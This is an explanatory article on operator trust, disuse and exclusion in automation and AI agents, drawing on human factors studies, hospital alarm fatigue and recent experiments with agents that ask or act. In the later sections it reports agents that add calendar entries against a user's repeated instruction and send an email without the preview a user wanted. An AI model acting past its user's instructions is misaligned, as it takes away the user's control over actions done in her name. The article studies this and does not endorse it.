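# When operators are left out of an AI agent's decisions: loss of trust, switching off, ignoring, and the cost of asking

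## What trust, disuse and exclusion mean

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending an email or changing a file, as well as giving answers. An operator is the person who supervises an agent or other automated system and is responsible for its results. Operators sometimes switch these systems off, or leave them running but ignore them, even when the systems work well. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, described this in paper mills and aircraft long before AI agents existed. One of their several explanations is that operators may stop using or supervising a system that leaves them out of its decisions.

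Suppose a manager asks an agent to deal with a supplier who has missed a delivery date. The agent writes a polite, accurate email and sends it. The manager would have written much the same thing, but she wanted to read it first, and she doesn't find out it was sent until the supplier replies. The next morning she withdraws the agent's permission to send email.

The explanation of her behaviour has three steps. Exclusion, meaning that a decision goes ahead without the operator being asked, told or able to change it, lowers her trust in the agent. Lower trust leads her to disable or ignore the agent. The work she loses as a result may matter more than the time saved by not waiting for her answer (the latency). Any of these steps may not happen, even if the others do. She may not mind the email at all. She may mind but keep using the agent because she has forty other messages to answer. Or she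 may switch it off and lose almost nothing, because it only wrote two emails a week.

### Trust and reliance

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (for them, a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as leaving the system on or acting on its output. Another definition treats trust as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us* analyzes these as the two definitions researchers cite most, and proposes that a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. For example, the manager can think highly of the agent's prose and still refuse to let it write to her largest customer because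 she thinks the risk is too high.

Lee and See place trust in a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Workload, the effort of engaging the system, perceived risk and confidence in one's own skill also help form the intention. Lack of time or a configuration error can then stop a person from acting on that intention.

People's trust in a system doesn't always match their reliance on it. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, reviewed studies in which people reported high trust but then chose manual control, and others in which people reported low trust but kept using even a poor system, particularly under heavy workload. The second pattern is easier to explain. An operator with too much to do has no time to do the task manually, so she uses a system she distrusts.

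A recent aviation experiment found the same gap. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators complete four trials of a simulated multitasking job, with automation that was 70 or 90 percent reliable. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust automation nor the trust they reported in this automation predicted how much they used it. The higher their workload, however, the more often they followed a prompt to switch the automation on. With 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, so it does not show that trust is irrelevant. It does mean that a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of what operators did. Hopko and Mehta (2021), in *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, also point out that workers may answer safety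 questions the way their employer would like.

A competent email could still lower the manager's trust in the agent. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which trust rests: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation), and purpose (why its designers built it and whether that matches what the operator wants). The manager has no complaint about performance, but she has learned that the agent sends without checking, which concerns process. She may also infer that its makers cared more about speed than about her say, which concerns purpose. Applying the theory to her case makes the first link of the chain plausible but is not evidence for it.

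The theory also suggests that the damage to trust could last. In laboratory studies that Lee and See review, a fault lowered trust most right away, and the effect then faded exponentially. But recovery depends on watching the system work. An operator can watch a display that marks possible targets without relying on it, but once she takes over a pump from its automatic controller, she can't see how the controller would behave. Lee and See offer this as one reason why trust doesn't fully recover after reliability improves. Similarly, an operator who no longer lets an agent send email can't see how well it would do so.

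### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined terms for describing how reliance on automation goes wrong. *Use* is an operator's voluntary choice to turn automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for how people will then perform, which tends to leave the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

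Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused an automated navigation system by not intervening when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so gave up some of the potential benefit.

Disuse and distrust both imply a judgement about how good the system is. Disuse means using a system less than its performance warrants, so an operator who rightly switches off a bad system isn't disusing it. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability *calibration*. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it. We therefore can't identify disuse just from the fact that an operator switched a system off. If the manager's agent had misaddressed one email in ten, the manager would have been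 right to withdraw its permission.

Disuse also has degrees. Drnec and colleagues describe a continuum from underusing a system to abandoning it for manual work. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which applies this research to AI, uses the word more narrowly, for refusing to use automation. Two forms matter for agents. *Disabling* is switching off a system or one of its functions, or restricting what it may do. *Ignoring* is leaving it on but no longer attending to its output. The manager has disabled one function and may be happy with the rest. This fits an experiment reported by Lee and See, in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

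### From manual control to full automation

Leaving the operator out is also a matter of degree. The standard way to describe the degrees is a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The wording below is close to the later version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The right-hand column applies the scale to the manager's email.

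| Level | What the computer does | The email to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no assistance | The manager writes and sends it |
| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives | The agent lists every reply she could make |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | It shows three drafts |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | It shows one draft, which she sends herself |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It sends the draft once she clicks "approve" |
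| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | It sends the draft in ten minutes unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the email and tells her so |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It sends the email and tells her if she enquires |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It reports only the emails it rates as important |
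| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | It sends the email, and she has neither say nor report |

The manager, who heard of her email from the supplier, had an agent at level 8 or above.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for exclusion. At level 5 the system waits for the operator's *consent* before it acts, while at level 6 it acts unless she uses her *veto*. Billings (1991) drew a similar continuum for pilots in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report on airliners, and called the two arrangements "management by consent" and "management by exception". They differ when the operator doesn't respond. If the manager is in a meeting with her phone off, an agent that needs her consent sends nothing, and an agent that she can only veto sends everything.

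Aircraft systems in Billings's time already varied widely on the scale. Ground proximity warning systems alerted pilots to terrain but left them to avoid it. The McDonnell-Douglas MD-11 reconfigured its own subsystems after certain hardware failures, and Billings remarked that this reduced the crew's role.

Critics complained that the scale gives designers no guidance. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that the original report never meant it to. A more practical difficulty is that a single number can hide differences between the parts of a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore separated four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. An email agent might read the inbox and compose replies unsupervised but still need consent to send them. The manager objected only to automating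 the last function, so a say over how the agent read the inbox would not have helped her.

### Four kinds of exclusion

The levels also show that an operator can lose her part in a decision in more than one way.

The manager may object that the agent doesn't ask her before it acts, a problem that begins at level 6, where it no longer needs her answer. She may also object that it doesn't tell her what it has done, which begins at level 8. These complaints need different remedies. If the agent notified her afterward, she would know what it had done, but she still wouldn't have had the look beforehand that she wanted.

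The operator may be *unable to change the result*. The scale handles this badly, because whether she can change the result depends as much on the action as on the system. If an agent at level 7 renames a file and tells her, she can rename it back, but if it sends an email, nobody may be able to recall it. A system can also ask for her opinion and then proceed as planned.

The last kind happens before the system runs, when designers and managers *do not consult the operators* about what it should do. The scale does not measure this. A company could impose an agent at level 5, with an approval button for every email, without finding out whether its staff wanted the agent or the button. The nearest established concept is Parasuraman and Riley's "abuse", but it matches only loosely, because abuse concerns disregard for how people will perform, and a design team could consult its operators at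 length and then disregard them.

A finding about one kind of exclusion does not necessarily apply to another. Mill workers who had no part in choosing a controller and a manager who had no chance to read an email may both stop using a system, but a remedy that helps the workers may not help the manager.

### Other reasons to stop using a system

Exclusion is only one candidate cause of disuse, and the older research gives more attention to others.

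The most obvious cause of lost trust is error. Lee and See report that trust tends to depend more on a system's worst behaviour than on its average behaviour. In the experiments they review, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one. Some evidence suggests that trust falls steeply once reliability drops below a certain point, but estimates of that point range from 90 percent down to 60, depending on the system. People who expect a system to be perfect may also abandon one that is merely good. False alarms are one kind of error, and Parasuraman and Riley name them as a common cause of disuse.

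It is hard to tell whether operators lose trust because they were excluded or because of errors, since excluding them also lets more errors through. When an agent asks before sending an email, its operator can catch a mistake that she would otherwise hear about from the recipient. If operators turn out to trust the agent that asks, they may be responding to the smaller number of embarrassing mistakes and not to being asked.

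Operators who trust themselves more than the system tend to prefer manual control, even though they may not perform better than it does. Lee and See cite a study in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in automation that experimenters had modelled on their behaviour and that performed exactly as well as they did. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. A manager with twenty years' experience of corresponding with suppliers might therefore switch off any agent, however often it asked her.

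An operator may also leave a system unused because of the work it creates. Setting it up, engaging it and checking it all take effort, and she may reasonably decide that the effort outweighs the benefit even when she trusts the system completely. This counts against the exclusion claim, because requests for approval add work, so a remedy for exclusion could also cause disuse.

Poor understanding is the explanation for lost trust that is hardest to separate from exclusion. Operators tend to trust a system whose workings they can follow, and computerisation can make those workings harder to follow. Lee and See quote a boiler operator who used to judge the furnace by its sound and the colour of the fire: "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." His discomfort could come from being excluded from decisions or only from losing information. An operator who isn't told about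 decisions also has little chance to learn how the system makes them, so exclusion may do harm at least partly by leaving operators with a poor understanding of the system.

A convincing test would have to give two groups of operators the same agent, with the same mistakes and the same explanations, and let the agent ask only one of the groups before it acts. It would also have to record what the operators did with the agent afterwards and how much they said they trusted it.

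## How to tell that operators have switched off or stopped listening

Disabling a system usually leaves a trace, because someone has to change a setting, but ignoring it often leaves none. Finding out how operators use a system therefore requires several measures, each of which can mislead on its own. The table applies five of them to the manager's email agent.

| Measure | What to record for the email agent | What it misses |
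|---|---|---|
| Share of time switched on | Hours the agent runs, out of the hours she works | Whether anyone reads what it produces |
| Functions restricted | Permissions she withdraws, with dates | Why she withdrew them |
| Override rate | Drafts she rejects or rewrites, out of all the drafts it shows her | Whether she was right to, and whether she read the ones she let through |
| Time taken to respond | Time from the draft's appearance to her answer | Whether she spent that time reading or was at lunch |
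| Outputs never opened | Drafts and reports she never opens, out of all it produces | Whether she read the ones she did open |

All of these measures need a denominator, because nine rejected drafts out of ten is a very different result from nine out of nine hundred. Disabling a permission can also distort the override rate. If the manager withdraws the permission that produced the worst drafts, she will reject a smaller share of the remaining drafts, and the agent will appear to have improved.

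### Hospital alarms

Alarms are the best-documented case. In the late 1980s the psychologist Robert Sorkin published an article called "Why are people turning off our alarms?" (listed in Acoustics Today, 2019). American hospitals still had the problem about 25 years later. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits most of those hospitals, reports that monitors, pumps and ventilators can produce several hundred alarm signals per patient per day, and that an estimated 85 to 99 percent need no clinical intervention. Staff may respond by ignoring the signals, turning down the volume, switching the alarm off, or moving its limits outside the safe range.

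Operators may also leave an alarm on and stop reacting to it. In 2010, a 60-year-old man with a head injury lay in intensive care while alarms signalled that his heart rate was rising and his blood oxygen was falling. Staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He had suffered irreversible brain damage and died several days later.

Between January 2009 and June 2012 the Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events, 80 of them fatal. In 36 of the events, someone had inappropriately turned off the alarm signals. Other contributing factors were absent or inadequate alarm systems (30), signals that staff could not hear in all areas (25) and improper settings (21), and a single event could have several factors. Hospitals mostly report such events voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns against using the reports to judge how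 often the events happen. The 36 cases show that switching off an alarm can contribute to serious harm, but not how often staff switch alarms off or how often they do so harmlessly. The Joint Commission still made alarm management a National Patient Safety Goal for 2014, as ECRI's *Alarm Management as a Patient Safety Goal* (2013) reported.

A log kept by the machine would supply the missing denominator but not the reasons. According to alarm guidance from London Health Sciences Centre, a Canadian hospital, the monitor stores an alarm's setting but not the reason for it. Under the same guidance, staff should turn respiratory monitoring off for patients on a ventilator, which already measures their breathing. The log entry would be the same whether a nurse turned the monitoring off for that reason or because they were tired of the noise.

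Another hospital policy, SoutheastHEALTH's *Alarm Management*, forbids staff to bypass an alarm or turn it down so low that nobody can readily hear it, and treats a bypass as a reportable patient safety event. These reports could record why staff bypass alarms. But where they rely on staff to report their own violations, they will probably miss many cases.

### Overridden alerts

Hospital software provides better counts of overridden warnings. It warns doctors as they prescribe, for example that two drugs interact or that a patient has an allergy, and records an override if the doctor continues anyway.

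*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts. In many of these studies, pharmacists or physicians also checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' charts, and judged 29 to 100 percent of them appropriate. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review of 44 studies that has not yet passed peer review, put the pooled override rate for drug-interaction alerts at 79.8 percent. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3 to more than 90 percent.

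A high override rate is therefore weak evidence that doctors have stopped listening. In one study of outpatient prescribing that Poly and colleagues include, doctors overrode 77 percent of allergy alerts and 60 percent of drug-interaction alerts. A hospital that looked only at these rates would worry more about the allergy alerts, even though the judges found 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate, compared with only 12 percent of the interaction overrides.

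An override can also be a considered response. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which clinicians overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". They may have meant it or just picked the quickest option. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at another hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. The most common reason, chosen in a third of the overrides, was that they would monitor the patient. In 13 percent they selected no reason. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that reasons such as "will monitor" give little insight into whether clinicians are tired of alerts.

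Breaking the override rate down by situation often helps more than asking for reasons. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 percent. The rate was 4 percent in emergency care and 57 percent in rheumatology. Whether the patient had taken such painkillers before made an even larger difference. Clinicians overrode 845 of 1,412 alerts for patients who had, but only 37 of the other 949. Clinicians who had stopped reading the alerts would have overridden both groups at similar rates.

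Sometimes the fault is in the alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a warning meant for staff admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. The clinician was not involved in the admission and could only dismiss the warning.

Low override rates are also hard to interpret. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports that emergency physicians overrode only 22 percent of their medication alerts. The full sample was 46,212 alerts from all departments. The emergency physicians may have found the alerts useful or accepted them without much thought. High approval rates for AI agents are ambiguous in the same way.

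People may also comply because the system leaves them little choice, so a high compliance rate doesn't by itself show that they are paying attention. At the hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts led to the interception of 3,321 of 3,427 prescriptions (97 percent), while reminders led to the interception of 517 of 52,146 (1 percent). The two levels covered different kinds of problem, so the difference isn't due only to whether the alert was mandatory.

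Response times can help to separate agreement from inattention. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia, who missed some alerts and dealt with others superficially, using mental shortcuts. A log would record a click for a superficial response just as for a careful one, but the superficial click would probably come sooner. Even a prompt response may not come from a person. ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry automated systems can't replace humans* recounts that, before a rail accident that killed two crew members, a device that sounded the horn also reset the cab's alertness monitor with every blast.

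Researchers rarely collect the data needed to resolve these ambiguities. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate, and two reported response times. Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of *appropriate* responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences such as workload. Nobody has yet validated this measure, but unlike a single override rate, it distinguishes a doctor who used to catch dangerous interactions and now misses them from one who has always dismissed a useless alert.

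### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

Even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it sounds. Take one that detects 95 percent of real events and sounds falsely in 5 percent of normal cases, and suppose that 1 case in 100 is real. Out of 10,000 cases:

- 100 are real, and the alarm sounds for 95 of them.
- 9,900 are normal, and the alarm sounds for 495 of them.

The alarm sounds 590 times and is right 95 times, or about 16 percent. OpenAnesthesia's *Clinical Alarms and Alarm Fatigue* calls this share the alarm's *positive predictive value*. Written as a formula:

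(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

An accurate alarm can still be wrong most of the time it sounds, mainly because real events are rare. If 1 case in 10 is real, an alarm that is 95 percent accurate will be right 68 percent of the time it sounds. If 1 in 1,000 is real, it will be right about 2 percent of the time. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully advertise the alarm as 95 percent accurate while its users find that it is nearly always wrong when it sounds.

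Silence from the alarm, however, is very informative, because only 5 of the 9,410 cases without an alarm involve a real problem. An operator may sensibly doubt every alarm and still rely on silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Counting only the alarms she dismissed would miss this reliance.

An operator who answers every alarm has to check about six to find one real event. She might reasonably not bother if the alarm means a printer may be low on paper, but if it means a patient may have stopped breathing, the six checks are worth making unless they keep her from someone in greater danger. This reasoning doesn't depend on her having been left out of decisions, because she would still have grounds to ignore many of the alarm's signals even if she had chosen it and set its threshold herself.

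Better detection would solve only part of this, because even a perfect sensor would produce nuisance alarms. OpenAnesthesia uses that term for alarms where something really has changed but the change isn't dangerous in that context, and distinguishes them from false alarms, where no danger exists.

### Under-using an aid that is better than you are

People also rely on some aids less than they should. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students act as quality inspectors, sorting products as intact or faulty by the length of bars on a screen. The students first worked alone and then with an aid that displayed "Sort out" in red or "Pass" in green. Half of them had an aid that was more accurate than they were, and the rest had a less accurate one. Half of each group learned after every decision whether they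 had been right. Students gained points towards a cash lottery for correct decisions and lost points for wrong ones.

Wiczorek and Meyer measured performance by sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), the ability to tell faulty products from intact ones. It is calculated from how often a person rejects faulty products (hits) and how often she rejects intact ones (false alarms). Each rate is converted to a position on the normal curve, and d′ is the distance between the two positions. Someone who guesses scores zero. The percentages below are approximate conversions from d′ that assume the person favours neither answer.

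| Who decides | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 1.79 | 81% |
| Better aid alone | 2.6 | 90% |
| Student with better aid, no feedback | 2.00 | 84% |
| Student with better aid and feedback | 2.48 | 89% |
| Weaker aid alone | 1.05 | 70% |
| Student with weaker aid, no feedback | 1.60 | 79% |
| Student with weaker aid and feedback | 1.61 | 79% |

Without feedback, students who had the better aid did not perform significantly better than students working alone, even though they would have scored higher by always following its advice. This is disuse in the strict sense, and feedback removed most of it. Students with the weaker aid should have ignored it, but they followed it often enough to do worse than they would have done alone.

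The results gave little support to the idea that people use an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Students' confidence in their own decisions did not predict how much they used the aid. Their trust in the aid after practice modestly predicted how much they relied on its green signals (a correlation of 0.31), but not whether they acted on its red ones. The correlation also appears to combine both groups. Students with the better aid trusted and relied on it more, so part of the correlation may reflect the aid's quality.

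Feedback increased use without detectably increasing trust. According to the paper's abstract, trust rose too, but the results section reports no effect. Students with the better aid rated their trust at 3.4 out of 5 with feedback and 3.3 without.

Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students saw the task as teamwork and felt they ought to contribute, whether or not their contribution helped, though the experiment didn't test this. The students under-used the aid even though it only offered suggestions and they made every decision themselves, so giving people the final say does not by itself prevent disuse.

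The participants were students in a one-hour session, and half of the products they saw were faulty. That made the better aid's red signals right 90 percent of the time. If only 1 product in 100 had been faulty, those signals would have been right about 8 percent of the time, and students would have had much better reason to ignore most of them.

### A test for disuse

Before calling low use disuse, compare it with the use that the system's accuracy warrants. This takes three measurements:

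1. How often the system is right on the operator's own cases, counting missed events and false alarms separately.
2. How well the operator does on the same cases without it.
3. What each kind of mistake costs, and how long it takes to check the system's output.

If the operator would do better by using the system more, the shortfall is disuse.

A single accuracy figure isn't enough for the first measurement. If only 1 case in 100 is real, an alarm that never sounds is right 99 percent of the time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb that an aid less than about 70 to 75 percent reliable may be worse than none. The same caution applies to that rule.

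An operator's impression of how reliable the automation is can't replace a measurement of its reliability. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which everyone used automation that was 75 percent reliable, but the experimenters told some participants that it was 60 percent reliable and others that it was 90 percent reliable. Even the participants who heard the correct figure later underestimated the automation's reliability.

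Suppose a technician answers only one in ten of the 590 alarms in the earlier example. Each check takes five minutes, so answering all of them would take 49 hours and find 95 real events, or about half an hour per event. She is right to ignore most of the alarms if a missed event causes ten minutes of rework, but ignoring them is disuse if a missed event stops a production line for a day.

A colleague could compare samples of the email agent's and the manager's messages without knowing who wrote which. If the agent's emails to suppliers contained no more serious mistakes than the manager's, and she now spends an hour a day writing them herself, withdrawing its permission was disuse. The colleague should judge emails to customers separately, because a mistake there may do far more harm. The manager could be right to keep the agent away from her largest customer even if she was wrong to stop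 it writing to suppliers.

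## Testing whether exclusion itself lowers trust

A test of whether exclusion itself lowers trust has to keep the agent's work the same and vary only whether the agent asks first. It is easy to change something else by accident. For example, a manager who is shown a draft letter to a supplier may improve it, so the supplier receives a better letter than the agent would have sent without asking.

Experiments in which people approve and edit an agent's plan have the same problem, because editing changes the work as well as giving people a say in it.

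The user's instructions matter too. If she told the agent to ask and it didn't, it has disobeyed her as well as excluded her.

| What the user told the agent | If it asks first | If it acts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | It obeys and involves her | It disobeys and excludes her |
| Never ask | It disobeys and involves her | It obeys and excludes her |
| Nothing | It involves her | It excludes her |

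The bottom row gives the cleanest comparison, because the user gave no instruction for the agent to disobey. An experiment that covers both of the other rows can also separate the effect of asking from the effect of obedience. Suppose obedience adds *o* points to the user's trust and asking adds *a* points. If she said "always ask", her trust will be *o* + *a* points higher for an agent that asks than for one that doesn't. If she said "never ask", her trust will be *o* − *a* points higher for an agent that just acts than for one that asks. The difference between these gaps is 2*a*. So if acting against her wishes lowers her trust more than asking against her wishes, asking itself raises trust.

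This assumes that the two effects add together, which may be wrong, because a user who has chosen not to have a say may not mind being left out at all.

### Choosing between agents that ask and agents that act

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do useful work before anyone asks for it. The 30 participants were students and working professionals, 26 of whom had used AI agents before. They read 14 scenarios and answered as if they were the user, so they had no actual agent to operate or switch off.

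In four of the scenarios, participants chose between two agents whose work was equally good. In two of these, the user wanted to approve the work first, and in the other two, the user had told the agent to go ahead. One agent in each pair followed the user's wishes and the other did the opposite. Participants chose the agent that followed the user's wishes in 106 of 120 comparisons (88.3 percent). On a five-point scale, they rated its decision to ask or act as 2.16 points more appropriate than the other agent's (95 percent confidence interval, 1.63 to 2.62).

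Participants strongly preferred the agent that followed the user's wishes, but this wasn't specifically a preference for being asked, because in half of the scenarios the agent that asked was the one that went against those wishes. How participants wanted such tasks handled for themselves, which they had said beforehand, made little difference to their choices. They picked the agent that followed the user's wishes in 85.7 percent of cases when those wishes matched their own, and in 90.6 percent when they didn't. Their own preferences should have mattered more if they had mainly been imagining how they would feel about being left out, so they seem to have judged whether the agent did what the user had said.

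A second set of choices is more informative about asking. The agent that followed the user's wishes did slightly incomplete work, while the other agent's work was complete. In one scenario, a user learning a language wanted to confirm a calendar entry for reviewing three new phrases before the agent added it. One agent added a complete entry without asking. The other asked first, but its draft left out the meaning of one phrase.

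When the user had required approval, 68.3 percent of participants' choices went to the incomplete agent that asked. When the user had delegated the task fully, only 15.0 percent went to the incomplete agent that acted, and the rest to the complete agent that asked a needless question. Participants minded an unwanted action much more than an unwanted question. The complete agent had gone against the user's wishes in both cases, so disobedience alone doesn't explain the difference.

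Participants may still have cared about the result, though. A user who sees a draft with a missing phrase can have it corrected before anything reaches her calendar, but if the agent has already added the entry, she has to repair it. With an unwanted question, she loses only the time it takes to answer. Participants may therefore have valued the chance to catch a mistake, and perhaps would not have cared about being asked if there had been no mistake.

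Participants did not always want to give the agent their attention immediately, either. In some scenarios, the agent could do extra work that would need ten minutes of review now but would not endanger any deadline or use up resources the user needed. In 64.4 percent of these comparisons, participants preferred the agent to do the work overnight and present it later. One participant who wanted it done immediately explained that nobody can correct an agent that makes a mistake while its user is asleep.

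### Losing trust and winning it back

Oh and colleagues also tested how trust changes over time.

 

Oh and colleagues had participants read the logs of four simulated weeks and rate their trust in the agent from 1 to 5 at Days 2, 4 and 7. The agent's work was correct throughout. In one log, it always handled the task as the user wished. In another, it kept acting when the user wanted to approve first. In a third, it kept asking when the user had told it to go ahead. In the last, its behaviour varied.

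| Agent's behaviour from one rating to the next | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Follows the user's wishes both times | +0.17 |
| Follows them, then goes against them | −1.86 |
| Goes against them, then follows them | +1.27 |
| Goes against them both times | −0.44 |

On average, a return to good behaviour restored about two-thirds of the trust lost after a breach. Some participants read a log in which the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again. Their trust was 4.43 after the first good action and 3.43 after the last, although they rated the last action as highly appropriate (4.71). One participant said there was "no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior."

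The ratings in that sequence probably came from only a few people. Whole-number ratings from all 30 participants could not average 4.71, but ratings from seven people, or a multiple of seven, could produce all three averages. The log also covers only one good action after the breach. In the laboratory studies that Lee and See reviewed, trust recovered gradually as people watched a system work, so a rating at Day 7 can't show whether trust in this agent would have recovered by Day 30.

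The breach combines exclusion with disobedience. In the published example, the user of the language-class agent tells it on Day 1 always to get her confirmation before adding a session or reminder, and she repeats this on Day 3. On Day 4 the agent adds both without asking and then reports what it has done. The slot is free, the details are right, and she can delete the entries at any time, so very little has gone wrong except that the agent ignored an instruction she had repeated the day before.

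Participants' comments fit this reading. One saw no major harm but lost trust because the agent "handled things differently from what was requested." Another stopped trusting an agent for the opposite reason, because it asked twice after the user had told it not to seek approval. People would likewise lose trust in an employee who ignored a clear request, whatever the request was about.

The questionnaire may also have made the drop larger. On the Day 4 page, participants were reminded of their earlier trust rating and then asked whether the agent should have checked first and whether it had. Anyone who had answered these questions once would know what to look for in the next log. Outside the study, a manager with forty messages waiting might not notice that the agent had skipped a step.

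Replacing the participants with AI models would not solve these problems. When Oh and colleagues had language models rate how far a user would trust various agents, the ratings depended much more on the quality of the work than on whether the agent had asked or acted as the user wished. Claude Opus 5, for example, matched the user's wishes in only 52.4 percent of cases, but the judges scored it 4.60 out of 5 for perceived competence. A test of exclusion that relied on such judges could easily miss an effect that people would show.

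### Delegation regret

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science undergraduates gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task they rated it from 1 to 5 on seven measures, with one question for each. The table gives the averages for three of the measures.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
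|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this when describing what was confusing or risky about the task, and 18 wanted a preview. Their wish for the agent to ask was significantly stronger on this task than on any other, and their trust was significantly lower than on every task except planning the schedule.

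Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*. The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without her authorisation. One student thought the agent had done a good job with the information it had, but still called it risky to let it send an email without a check. The researchers distinguish this from *automation surprise*, in which an operator, such as a pilot, doesn't understand what a system has done or why.

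This study avoids the problem of disobedience because the agent was told to write and send an email, and it did both. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review in case there was something to add or leave out.

But students also gave the email task the lowest score for success. The emails may have been worse than the agent's other work, which could itself have lowered trust, or students may have marked the task down because the agent didn't ask them. The averages fit either explanation. Even for the email task, average trust was slightly above the middle of the scale.

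The comparison with the file check has another weakness. Pochampally and colleagues designed the file check as the high-stakes task, since submitting the wrong file could lose a student marks. They conclude that high stakes are not enough to make people withdraw trust, and suggest that it matters more whether an action can be undone and whether outsiders see it. But the agent only said which file was ready and didn't submit it, so there was little for a student to approve. They acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways and that their design can't separate the effects of those differences.

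In the schedule task, the agent saved a schedule to the student's folder without mentioning it, and 8 of the 20 students were surprised to find the file. Average trust was still 3.85, about the same as on the tasks where nothing like this happened. Leaving people uninformed may not lower trust much when the action is harmless and they can delete the result.

Every student used the same version of the agent, so nobody knows how they would have rated one that showed them the email first. They all did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, so they may have been reacting partly to the session's first surprise. The email went to a test account, and Pochampally and colleagues argue that real professors and deadlines would have made the reaction stronger. That seems likely for a first encounter, but none of the students had used a comparable agent before, so some of their unease might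 fade with practice.

In a survey at the end of the session, 18 of the 20 students rated the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and 14 rated it more capable. None ruled out using it again. Nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks, while seven would use it for many everyday ones. Restricting an agent this way could become disuse, but it could also be a sensible response to an agent that sends email without a preview.

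### Why people might want a say whatever the result

Research on fairness gives one reason to expect that asking operators matters even when their answers don't change the decision. Psychologists call the chance to give an opinion about a decision *voice*. People may value voice because it can improve the outcome, or because it shows that someone takes them seriously.

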